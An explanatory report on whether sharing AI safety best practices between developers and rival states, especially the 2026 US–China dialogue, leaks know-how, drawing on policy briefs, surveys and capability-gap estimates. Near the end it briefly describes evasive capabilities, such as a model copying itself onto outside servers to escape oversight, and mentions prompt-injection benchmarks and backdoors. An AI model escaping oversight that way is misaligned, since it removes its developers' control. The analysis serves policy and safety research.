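# Best-practice discussions among AI developers and the proliferation of dangerous capabilities

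## What AI developers discuss, with whom, and what could spread

Companies that build powerful AI models discuss how to test them, protect them from theft and release them. They do this with competitors at home, companies abroad and, through experts and officials, rival states. A best practice here is a procedure that experts or developers recommend for reducing the risks of building or releasing AI. Sharing these procedures could make AI safer, but it could also teach listeners something about building dangerous systems, which is a serious concern when they work for a rival.

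### The US–China dialogue of 2026

At a gala in New York on 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a new dialogue with China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", in words AFP quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

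The idea dates from May at the latest, when Bessent told CNBC during President Trump's visit to Beijing that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the models away from non-state actors (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He added that the US could hold such talks because it was ahead. He also wanted the protocol to carry "US best practices, US values", which the US would then roll out to the world, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. By November he was talking about testing and human oversight.

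In between, the United States and China held a summit in Washington in September. Shortly before it, they proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Sedensky (2026) described in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. At the summit, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. China's foreign ministry announced that the next exchange would take place in November. The White House described the outcome in similar terms but called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

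Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would contain, when negotiators would settle them or how they would apply, as WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted. Also on 20 November, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China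 leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder whom AFP consulted before the Shenzhen meeting, wanted to know what would count as an "incident" (a stolen model or a market crash, for example) and who would be at each end of the channel. Even less is known about the plans to discuss best practices. In his quoted remarks, Bessent named a subject but did not say which tests the two sides would describe, whether officials or company engineers would describe them, or how much technical detail they would give. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention testing or best practices, so for now American statements are the only evidence for that part of the agenda.

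Both governments have kept competing in the meantime. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which draws on CNBC, reports that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Four days later Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead. An American who explains a testing method to a Chinese counterpart is therefore helping someone whose progress the US government is trying to hold back, so it is important to establish whether the explanation helps only with safety.

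Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had asked that question two and a half years earlier, in *Topics for track IIs* (May 2024). They considered what American and Chinese experts could discuss about the risks of advanced AI without leaking sensitive information, and placed developers' best practices among the lower-risk topics, for reasons that need separate examination. Their brief covers only leaks that arise from the topics on the agenda, and excludes, for instance, the chance that attending makes a participant an easier target for spies. It also does not address how much leakage a country should accept in return for fewer accidents.

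### Who is in the room

Guest and Williams wrote about one kind of meeting, but developers' practices also come up in at least two other kinds. The consequences of a leak depend on who is present.

The first setting is an association of developers in one country. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all US companies, founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models. Its members exchange information under an agreement on what they may share. They are commercial competitors, but each probably already knows how to build a powerful model, and they answer to the same government. A company that makes a careless remark may lose its lead over a competitor, but the remark does not by itself pass anything to a foreign rival. Companies also have legal reasons to keep quiet. Experts at a workshop in May 2023 named antitrust law and liability as obstacles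 to shared practices. Competitors who coordinate can attract the attention of regulators, and a risk that a company has identified and disclosed can become evidence in a lawsuit.

Developers also exchange practices under international commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. The first signatories included Zhipu AI from China and companies from the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and France. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which safeguards apply at which level of capability. Much of the exchange under these commitments takes place in public documents, so developers have to assume that anyone may read what they write. They also have time for lawyers and security staff to review the text before it is published.

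In track II dialogues, private citizens of different countries, usually experts, meet unofficially to talk in person. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together scientists from China, the US and elsewhere, who agreed on "red lines" that AI development should not cross. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run another series, on AI and international security. Many people who attend such meetings have probably never had access to the internals of an unreleased model, so they have little sensitive information to reveal. Employees of leading developers have more, and Guest and Williams note that developers may be wary of sending staff for this reason. They expected much of their analysis to hold for "track 1.5" meetings too, which are unofficial but include some government officials.

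The dialogue that Bessent described differs from these settings because governments run it. Officials may know more than academics about their country's most sensitive systems. They can also get permission to reveal something, which a professor at a track II meeting cannot. If the two governments bring in company engineers to explain how they test models, the dialogue will become more like the other settings, but with a rival state taking part.

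### What counts as a best practice

Guest and Williams drew examples of best practices from a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) conducted the survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, to find out which practices already had broad support among experts. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They used "AGI labs" to mean companies that aim to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Microsoft and Meta, which do similar research.

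Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts, chosen for their knowledge and experience in the field, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Twenty-five of them worked at AI developers. The questionnaire had 50 statements of the form "AGI labs should ...", drawn from companies' existing and planned practices, the research literature and talks with colleagues. Respondents had to answer 30 of them and could skip the other 20. They rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or chose "I don't know". The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or 13 to 22 seconds a statement.

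On average, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with each statement. The table lists the five practices that Schuett and colleagues report first, then three that relate to the spread of dangerous systems, then three that would put developers in contact with one another.

| AGI labs should ... | Agreed | Disagreed | Number asked or answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| assess risks before deploying a powerful model | 98.0% | 0.0% | 51 |
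| test models for dangerous capabilities | 98.0% | 0.0% | 51 |
| commission third-party audits of models | 98.0% | 2.0% | 51 |
| restrict how people can use powerful models | 98.0% | 0.0% | 51 |
| commission external red teams | 98.0% | 2.0% | 51 |
| protect themselves against espionage | 97.4% | 2.6% | 38 |
| comply with information security standards | 78.4% | 5.9% | 51 |
| not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is safe | 84.3% | 13.7% | 51 |
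| share threat intelligence and news of security incidents | 92.1% | 0.0% | 38 |
| let other labs' researchers scrutinise models before deployment | 59.0% | 15.4% | 39 |
| notify other labs before deploying powerful models | 42.1% | 13.2% | 38 |

A red team is a group that deliberately attacks or misuses a system to find its weaknesses. Here, 98% of respondents means 50 of 51.

The figure for security standards was weaker mostly because seven people chose "I don't know". Forty agreed and three disagreed. Schuett and colleagues attribute this to their own wording, which gave as examples two technical standards that some respondents may not have recognised. By contrast, seven people disagreed with the statement on open-sourcing and none chose "I don't know". Open-sourcing a model here means letting anyone download it, so agreeing meant supporting a limit on a kind of openness that many researchers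 value.

The last three rows bear most directly on conversations between developers. Experts supported companies warning each other about attackers. They were much less supportive of letting a competitor's researchers examine a model before its release, and advance notice to other labs was the only one of the 50 practices that failed to win a majority. The survey cannot confirm that fear of leaks explains this, because respondents were not asked for their reasons, and 28.9% of those who answered on advance notice neither agreed nor disagreed. Respondents from the labs, who would have the most to lose, were more supportive of mutual scrutiny than academics were, though the difference was not statistically significant.

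These numbers show what experts recommend, but they are not evidence that the practices work. Schuett and colleagues also suspected that abstract wording had increased agreement. Almost anyone can agree that a developer should commission red teams, but people may disagree about who should be on the team, what access it should have to the model and what the company must do if the team succeeds. The survey left such questions for later discussion, and they are the ones developers would want to hear about from each other.

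The sample also has a Western bias. Thirty-three respondents agreed to be listed, and every institution listed is Western, as Guest and Williams observed. The other 18 stayed anonymous. Schuett and colleagues conceded that their invitations probably favoured experts they already knew. The results therefore cannot show whether Chinese developers would endorse the same practices or have good ones of their own.

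### Know-how, weights and access

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm. Many such capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve good or bad ends. Skill at reading and writing computer code is the standard example. AsiaOne reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software and that banks were making urgent repairs. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use the same tool to break in.

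Proliferation is the spread of dangerous capabilities to more actors. It can take three forms.

One thing that could spread is know-how, the knowledge of how to build or improve an AI system. Someone who learns which training data and methods produced a strong model can try to make a similar one. They will still need chips, engineers and money, so know-how rarely gives them a new capability immediately. But once shared, it is hard to take back, and it can help with every model they build afterwards.

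Capabilities can spread more directly through model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. A thief can steal them, or the developer can publish them, which makes the model open-weight. The recipient does not need to understand how the developer trained the model, and the developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's machines.

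Finally, access means using a model that stays on the developer's computers, usually through an online service. A criminal with an account may be able to use a dangerous capability without owning any part of the system. Developers can screen customers, monitor use and close accounts, so access spreads capabilities less than possession of the weights does. But a customer who collects enough of a model's outputs can train another model on them, a technique known as distillation, and so obtain a model with some of the original's abilities.

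Guest and Williams use "proliferation" more narrowly, for the spread of information about how to build systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. That is roughly the first form, and the only one that a conversation can cause directly. Conversations can still contribute to the other forms indirectly, for example if a speaker explains how a company stores its weights and a listener passes the explanation to a thief. Bessent's remark in May concerned weights and access. He wanted best practices that would stop non-state actors from getting hold of models that already existed.

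### Revealing a capability without spreading it

Meetings can also reveal what a developer's or country's AI systems can do, against its wishes, without revealing how the systems were built. Guest and Williams call this unintended capabilities disclosure.

Suppose a scientist at a dinner mentions that her company's unreleased model can break into the control software of a power station. This is disclosure, because her listeners learn what the model can do but are no closer to having one like it. If she also describes the training data that gave the model this skill, she passes on know-how, which is proliferation. Proliferation can also happen without disclosure, if she shares a useful training method but never mentions what her company achieved with it.

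"Unintended" refers to the wishes of the government or company, not the speaker's. A disclosure still counts as unintended if the speaker talked freely because she thought candour would build trust. A government that reveals its own capabilities on purpose, say as part of an arms control agreement, falls outside the definition. This matters for the official dialogue between Washington and Beijing, where the two sides may have chosen to reveal part of what they tell each other about their models.

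## The argument that these discussions carry little risk

Guest and Williams judged that discussing developers' best practices is low-risk, but they gave their reasons in a few sentences scattered through a longer brief. Together with later work, those reasons make an argument with four premises:

1. A conversation spreads know-how only if someone conveys non-public technical detail, meaning unpublished information about a system's architecture, training data, training methods or security.
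2. Developers can discuss best practices without giving such detail.
3. The practices they agree on mostly codify what all parties already know.
4. Whatever slips out adds little to what rivals learn by other routes.

Premises 1 and 2 come from Guest and Williams. Premise 3 comes from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which compares the risks of several kinds of joint work. A version of premise 4 appears in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, which presents it as a counterargument and only partly accepts it.

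If premises 1 and 2 are true, a safe conversation is possible. Premise 3 is a reason to expect most conversations will be safe, and premise 4 is a fallback for when somebody says too much. A person can therefore reject premise 4 and still think the discussions are low-risk, which is roughly RAND's position.

This conclusion covers only the spread of know-how, and the discussions could have unwelcome effects even if nothing leaks. RAND points out that even non-technical help with safety could lead a rival to trust its AI systems more and use them more boldly, including in its armed forces.

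### A slip in the key sentence

Guest and Williams misstate their own view of discussing best practices. They wrote that discussing these practices is "unlikely to contribute to proliferation insofar as it is difficult" to do so without also discussing non-public technical details. Read literally, this means that a conversation is safer when it is harder to keep technical details out of it. They meant the opposite, and the sentence needs "except" before "insofar as".

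Two sentences later they made the parallel claim about unintended capabilities disclosure and included the exception, writing that the likelihood of disclosure is low "apart from insofar as" the discussion involves non-public information about capabilities. Their section on international governance confirms the reading, since it describes topics as having low proliferation risk if they do not involve non-public technical details.

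With the missing word restored, the claim is that the risk is low to the extent that people can leave the details out. Guest and Williams offered little evidence on how far people can do this. They named some practices that experts support, called the topic low-risk overall, and warned that the risk grows if participants share non-public information or go into much technical detail.

### How little it takes to give something away

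"Non-public technical detail" can be as little as a single remark. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, such as testing whether a method still works in a larger model, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Suppose an engineer hears someone from a rival company say that a certain published method "didn't work for us at scale". She already knew how the method works, but she may now be able to skip an expensive experiment.

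This example is consistent with premise 1, because the remark was unpublished information about a training method and so counts as non-public technical detail, but it is a problem for premise 2. To keep know-how out of a conversation, speakers have to avoid both explaining secret methods and sharing their judgments of public ones, and people in the same field share such judgments all the time.

Premise 1 also leaves out a less direct kind of help. Epoch AI describes a possible "four minute mile" effect, in which one company's breakthrough shows others that something is possible, prompting them to work on it too. When OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), several other companies produced their own within months. OpenAI had announced o1 publicly, so no leak was involved. But if a participant in a private meeting accidentally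 revealed that an unreleased model could do something new, the listeners might redirect their research in the same way without learning anything about the methods. That would count only as unintended capabilities disclosure, but it could still bring them closer to a dangerous capability.

### Useful lessons are often unpublished

Some useful conversations need no technical detail. Two companies could compare how long before a launch their red teams start work, whom the teams report to and whether a bad result can delay the release. None of this would help a listener build a model.

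RAND gives the example of incident reporting. In January 2025 China had three regulations on AI systems, all of which required some form of it. American policymakers were discussing similar schemes but did not know how best to design one, so they could have learned from China's experience. RAND also suggests comparing risk management frameworks, "red lines" for dangerous behaviour, and lessons from setting up a government safety institute. According to RAND, the United States may have more to learn from China on subjects like these than on technical safety, where American researchers are well ahead.

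Other useful lessons are harder to separate from the systems they came from. Guest and Williams conceded this about two related topics. They wrote that a discussion of which AI dangers need international action might be more productive if participants could cite experiments with unreleased systems, and that a discussion of recent safety research might go better if participants could describe new problems they had seen in their own non-public models. But it would be hard to describe such a problem without revealing something about the model's design and abilities.

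The same difficulty arises whenever developers learn a best practice from a particular model. For example, a company that tests an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities may learn that its usual tests miss something. Other developers would want to know what the tests missed and why. If the company shares only what it has already published, it reveals little, but the discussion is also of little benefit because the others could have read it already.

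Meetings that stick to public information still let people question each other's claims about risk and find out whether their counterparts share their worries, which they can't learn from a published paper. RAND adds that contact now may build the relationships and trust needed for deeper cooperation later. These benefits are diplomatic, though, and would be less useful to a developer looking for help with its testing.

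Guest and Williams did not apply premise 2, that the conversation can avoid sensitive detail, to every topic they recommended. For tests of whether an AI system could escape human oversight, they proposed sharing technical insights "that participants have found but not published". They thought a rival would struggle to use that ability against another country, so they accepted some risk of leakage in return for better tests.

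Bucknall and colleagues encountered the same trade-off in two other areas. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, but the researchers noted that information about incidents that never became public may be crucial for estimating risks. They also wrote that each organisation must keep its specific measures for protecting model weights confidential, which leaves rivals to work on general standards. A company that has just found a weakness in its security would probably learn more from another company's specific measures.

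Premise 2 is sound for practices that concern how a company organises itself, such as who signs off a release, but weaker for practices that are technical work. These include several of the practices that experts supported most strongly in the survey by Schuett and colleagues, such as dangerous-capability tests and red teaming. Developers can agree that everyone should do these things without revealing anything, but nearly all the experts agreed on that in 2023, so there is not much left to discuss about whether to do them.

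### Four kinds of cooperation compared

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of technical safety work rivals could do together with the least risk. They looked at four areas. Verification means using technical methods to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer says it used in training. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul to publish. Infrastructure means shared resources for safety research, from software packages to a jointly owned computing cluster. Evaluations are tests of what a system can do and how safe it is.

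For each area they considered four risks. Joint work could push forward the world's most advanced AI capabilities, since some safety methods also make systems more capable. It could help a rival catch up with the leader. It could expose other sensitive information. For instance, to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks, researchers may need to know how those networks are built. Finally, it could give a rival the chance to do harm directly, such as by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides will use.

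| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

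Protocols are the only area with the lowest rating for all four risks. Bucknall and colleagues reasoned that people who write a protocol are putting existing knowledge into an agreed form, so they are unlikely to discover anything that makes AI more powerful. If they choose subjects that everyone already understands, no one learns anything that would help them catch up. They can also leave out matters of national security, and they do not need to handle each other's systems, which removes most opportunities for sabotage.

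The remaining danger that Bucknall and colleagues saw in protocols is political, because governments and companies have sometimes used international standards to favour their own industries. Bessent wanted to spread American practices and values, so China may well suspect the United States of trying this. But a dispute over whose practices prevail would not in itself spread know-how.

These ratings are expert judgement. Bucknall and colleagues did not count leaks, study recordings of meetings or test what participants had learned. They also did not explain where "minimal" ends and "moderate" begins, so the ratings are better for comparing the areas than for estimating the size of any risk. The paper has 22 authors from a range of institutions, which gives the judgement some weight. However, the paper is not fully independent of the earlier brief, because Saad Siddiqui, one of its two lead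 authors, had advised Guest and Williams, and another author worked at their institute.

The low risk rating also depends on which subjects the parties choose. Bucknall and colleagues wrote that cooperation on protocols "could focus on areas where all parties have shared knowledge" to keep the risk down, but governments may not follow that advice. Bucknall and colleagues also accepted that the risk of exposing sensitive information may depend on how specific the protocols are, yet they saw room to make shared protocols more detailed than existing ones. More detail would make a protocol more useful to developers but weaken the reason for rating it as safe.

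They suggested limiting the problem by writing protocols that specify outcomes and leave the methods open. For example, a protocol could require that no single employee be able to copy a model's weights, without specifying how a company should arrange this. Each developer would then work out its own method and keep it private. But the protocol would not help a company that does not know how to meet the requirement.

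"Best practice" here also covers more than one row of the table. A rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities before release is a protocol, but an explanation of how to run the tests belongs under evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues saw more risk in every column for evaluations, partly because testers learn how to get the strongest possible performance out of a model. The "minimal" ratings apply to the exchange on testing that Bessent announced if it covers only rules about when to test and who should see the results, but the ratings for evaluations fit better if engineers explain their methods.

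### Do the parties already know it?

Premise 3 is mainly about the finished document, but developers can also reveal information in the talks that lead up to it. Before two developers can agree on a standard for red teaming, each may have to explain why its own approach works, and that explanation can contain much more than the standard they adopt. Participants may therefore learn something new even if the final protocol only codifies knowledge they already shared.

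Guest and Williams listed "surfacing new best practices" among the benefits of track II dialogues and suggested that Chinese experts may have identified valuable practices that are not yet widely known elsewhere. To the extent that this is true, the parties do not already know everything they discuss. This need not be dangerous. China's experience with incident reporting would be new to many Americans, but they would learn nothing from it about building a model. However, such a conversation is safe because it is not technical (premise 2), not because of premise 3.

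In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents that they had collected in April 2024, including regulations, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. They marked each passage that dealt with a risk or a way of governing AI, then graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak. They found at least moderate overlap in every major category of risk except privacy. Topics with strong or moderate overlap included transparency, the reliability of systems and the need to involve many groups in governing AI.

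This supports premise 3 only in part. It suggests that Chinese and American institutions worry about similar things and favour some similar responses, which would make it easier to agree on general practices. It does not show whether their engineers know the same techniques, since two companies can both promise to make their models reliable when only one knows how. The grades also rest on the researchers' own reading of the texts. Two of them graded each overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not use a formal measure of agreement between coders.

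### How far behind the followers are

Premise 4 is plausible because the developers behind the leaders are not very far behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models, whose weights stay with their developers, by an average of four months since January. It based this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings by date, put the average lag at around three months in October 2025.

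In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimated that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in cyberattack capabilities. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests in which a model has to attack a simulated network without human help. On one of these, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considered the longer tests weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

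AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. A newer estimate from Epoch AI weakens the evidence for that. On 16 October 2026 it put GLM-5.3, by then the top open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, six to seven months behind the best closed models. The two organizations used different tests, so their results do not show that the gap has widened again. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave GLM-5.2 a less positive assessment than AISI did, finding it still significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

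For talks between Washington and Beijing, the gap between American and Chinese models matters more than the gap between open and closed ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

These figures make it unlikely that a secret about how to build a model will stay valuable for years, but they do not establish premise 4. They measure how well models perform, and a company can keep pace by inventing its own methods as well as by learning other people's. We also cannot use them to isolate what conversations contribute, because they already include the effect of any help that followers got from talking to the leaders.

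### The other ways to learn

How much a conversation adds depends on what rivals can learn without it. One source is publication. Companies describe some of their work in papers and release some models for anyone to study, and other researchers can often reconstruct much of what was left out. Epoch AI recounts that a small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information about it.

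People also change jobs and take their knowledge with them. Epoch AI mentions moves from OpenAI to Mistral, a smaller French company, as well as gossip among researchers. An engineer who joins a competitor can answer questions about her old employer's methods for months, whereas a speaker at a dialogue might have an hour. Leading companies also learn from smaller ones by recruiting their staff and reading their papers.

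Rivals can steal information too. Guest and Williams noted that the US government was trying to prevent the theft of model weights, including by other states. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, considered China "almost certain" to keep using economic espionage and recruiting foreign talent. The forecast comes from a firm that sells protection against such threats. It does not measure how much anyone has taken from AI developers, and successful thefts may never become known.

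There is more evidence of distillation. Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, though about 4 billion can be enough to transfer many of a strong model's abilities. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies have stayed close to the leaders through large-scale distillation and gaps in US export controls, but it competes with these companies, so we should be careful with its account. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make training several times more efficient, though probably not ten times, and that leading companies can limit it by keeping their best models for selected customers.

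The cost of computing power also supports premise 4. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI points out that even a company that learned a competitor's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the competitor would keep advancing in the meantime. A company trying to catch up may be held back more by a shortage of chips than of ideas.

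A rival that already has many sources of information can still gain from another, because the sources provide different things and some make others more valuable. A company that distils a model gets examples of what the model does, but no instructions for using them. Researchers have often found that training on a stronger model's outputs unexpectedly makes the new model worse, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in the AI research newsletter Interconnects. A remark about how to choose among outputs would therefore be more useful to a company that has billions of words of them, but no reliable way of using them, than to a company that has none.

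Spending on experiments can also support either side. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for the final training of their models. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that knowledge from other companies has not spared them the cost of running their own experiments. It also means they still have a lot to learn, and that a hint about which experiments to skip would be especially useful to companies that cannot afford many.

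### What a few months are worth

RAND replies more directly to premise 4. It accepts that China's highly skilled researchers would eventually discover most of what American researchers know, so secrecy may only delay them. But it argues that a technical lead of "even just months" could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading companies becomes much faster. AI itself could cause this, because companies with the best models and the most computing power can use both to speed up their research. A lead of the same number of months would then represent more progress. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought such gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

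When a lead is short, a small leak can erase a large part of it. If a rival is four months behind and a conversation saves it one month of experiments, the lead shrinks by a quarter. The one month saved is hypothetical, since none of these works estimates how much time a leak at a dialogue would save, and an ordinary exchange about red teaming might save none.

In cybersecurity, a delay of a few months is already useful. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a similar tool without the same safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that one such tool, GLM-5.3, had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.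 Anything that made a model like that available a month earlier would leave defenders a month less to prepare.

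## How describing a safety practice can reveal how a system is built

Discussions of best practices are low-risk only if speakers keep non-public technical details out of them. A speaker explaining how a company audits a model for misuse can inadvertently reveal details of how the company built it. Explaining how the company protects its model weights can help someone steal them, and explaining how it runs an evaluation or applies a safety technique can teach a rival to get more out of its own models.

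### Auditing a model for misuse

Nearly all the experts in the 2023 survey wanted outside audits, and a developer can say that it commissions them without revealing anything about its models. But Guest and Williams warned that explaining in detail how a developer audits for misuse "might expose key facts about the models' architectures or training data" (a model's architecture is the arrangement of its components). They thought such facts could make it easier for others to replicate an advanced system.

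They did not describe how this would happen. Suppose, for example, that a company wants to know whether its model could help someone make a poison. Its auditors search the training data for relevant chemistry and find that most of it came from one collection of documents. They then train a small trial model without that collection to see whether the dangerous knowledge disappears. An engineer who explains this at a meeting has told her listeners what the company trained on, and may also have told them how much one collection contributed to the model's general skill at chemistry.

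Describing a safety practice can also reveal a model's architecture. Many large models send each piece of text to only a few of their specialised sub-networks. If auditors check whether dangerous questions always go to the same sub-networks, anyone who describes that check reveals that the model is built this way. Guest and Williams note that some evaluation methods suit only certain architectures, so discussing the method may reveal the architecture.

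The damage depends on what the listeners could already guess. They gain little from hearing that a model shares its design with many published models. The mix of training data is probably more useful to them, because a company would otherwise have to find a good mix through its own experiments. Guest and Williams gave no case of a rival copying anything from a description of an audit, so the risk is plausible but has no known example.

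Developers can discuss the terms of an audit without revealing how their systems are built. For example, Guest and Williams suggested talking about how much access auditors should have. Two companies can agree that auditors need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, without describing those workings to each other.

### Protecting the weights

A description of how a company stores its weights contains no know-how, but it could help someone steal them.

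Guest and Williams proposed discussing only those measures that are no easier to bypass once people know the details. Publication norms (rules about which research to publish) pass this test, because a person who knows exactly why a company withheld a paper still does not have the paper. Guest and Williams thought that practices for letting people use a model without giving them its weights would probably pass too. Detailed information about how a company secures its weights might fail.

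Bucknall and colleagues looked for parts of weight security that rivals could still work on together. They suggested joint research on cryptography for protecting very large models, and on ways for an outsider to confirm that a company has proper security without access to the weights. They also suggested common specifications for hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that guard encryption keys. They pointed to international work on cryptographic standards as a precedent, in which countries agreed on security frameworks but kept their implementations private.

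Good cryptography stays secure when an attacker knows its design, as long as the key is secret. But a company's protection also depends on which employees can copy files, which machines connect to the internet and how quickly anyone would notice an unusual transfer. A thief could use a description of any of these.

Checking a rival's claims can also reveal its security measures. Bucknall and colleagues noted that inspectors who enter a data centre to confirm how much computing power it holds may see its security systems.

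### How evaluations teach elicitation

A test for a dangerous capability can give false reassurance if the model performs below its best. A developer may ask for help with a cyberattack, get a poor answer and conclude that the model is harmless, when a more persistent user would have got a good one. Testers therefore use elicitation, which means trying to draw out the most the model can do. They prompt it in different ways, fine-tune it (train it further on a narrow set of examples) or give it tools.

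The same methods work outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues cite the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Testers find this instruction valuable, and developers have included it in some reasoning models' system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question.

That instruction is public, but an unpublished one that worked equally well could be very valuable to a rival. A company can use most know-how only in the next model it trains, but it can try a new way of prompting on a model it already has. Elicitation methods may be among the most useful things a developer short of chips could learn from a conversation.

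An evaluation also provides a way to measure progress. Bucknall and colleagues pointed out that someone trying to build a dangerous capability into a system could use a test for it as a guide. They also described "benchmark-chasing", in which developers work to raise their scores on a difficult test because it exists. This could help if the test measures safety.

RAND also raised the possibility that developers could use an evaluation of cyberattack skills to train those skills into a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the developer adjusts it to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This requires tasks and a reliable way to tell success from failure, and many evaluations contain both. For example, AgentDojo is a public benchmark that tests whether AI agents (models that act through software tools) follow instructions planted by an attacker.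 It scores an agent by checking the state of a simulated environment after the agent acts (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Safety, or Just Capability?*). A company could use a similar scoring system for training.

RAND did not name an evaluation that anyone had reused in this way. To train on a test, a rival would also need the tasks and the scoring software, and a description at a meeting provides neither. The risk is greater when organisations exchange whole test suites, especially if the tasks are hard to write and the recipient has few of its own.

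Sharing general-purpose testing software is less of a concern. Government AI safety institutes from several countries have run a joint trial using two such packages, Inspect from the UK and Moonshot from Singapore. Bucknall and colleagues thought cooperation on such software would probably avoid the risks of sharing evaluation methods, since the software need not include elicitation techniques.

### Offensive and evasive capabilities

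Guest and Williams thought some evaluations were riskier to share than others. They distinguished between two kinds of dangerous capability. Offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of how to build a biological weapon, can harm people directly. Evasive capabilities would help an AI system with unintended goals escape human oversight, for example by copying itself onto a server that its developer does not control.

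They considered it safer to tell a rival how to test for evasive capabilities than how to test for weapons capabilities. Testers often use elicitation, which makes a model more likely to show the capability they are testing for, so explaining the test can amount to explaining how to acquire the capability. A government would understandably refuse to give a rival that kind of help with weapons. Evasive capabilities worried them less, because a system that escapes all human control would escape the rival's control too.

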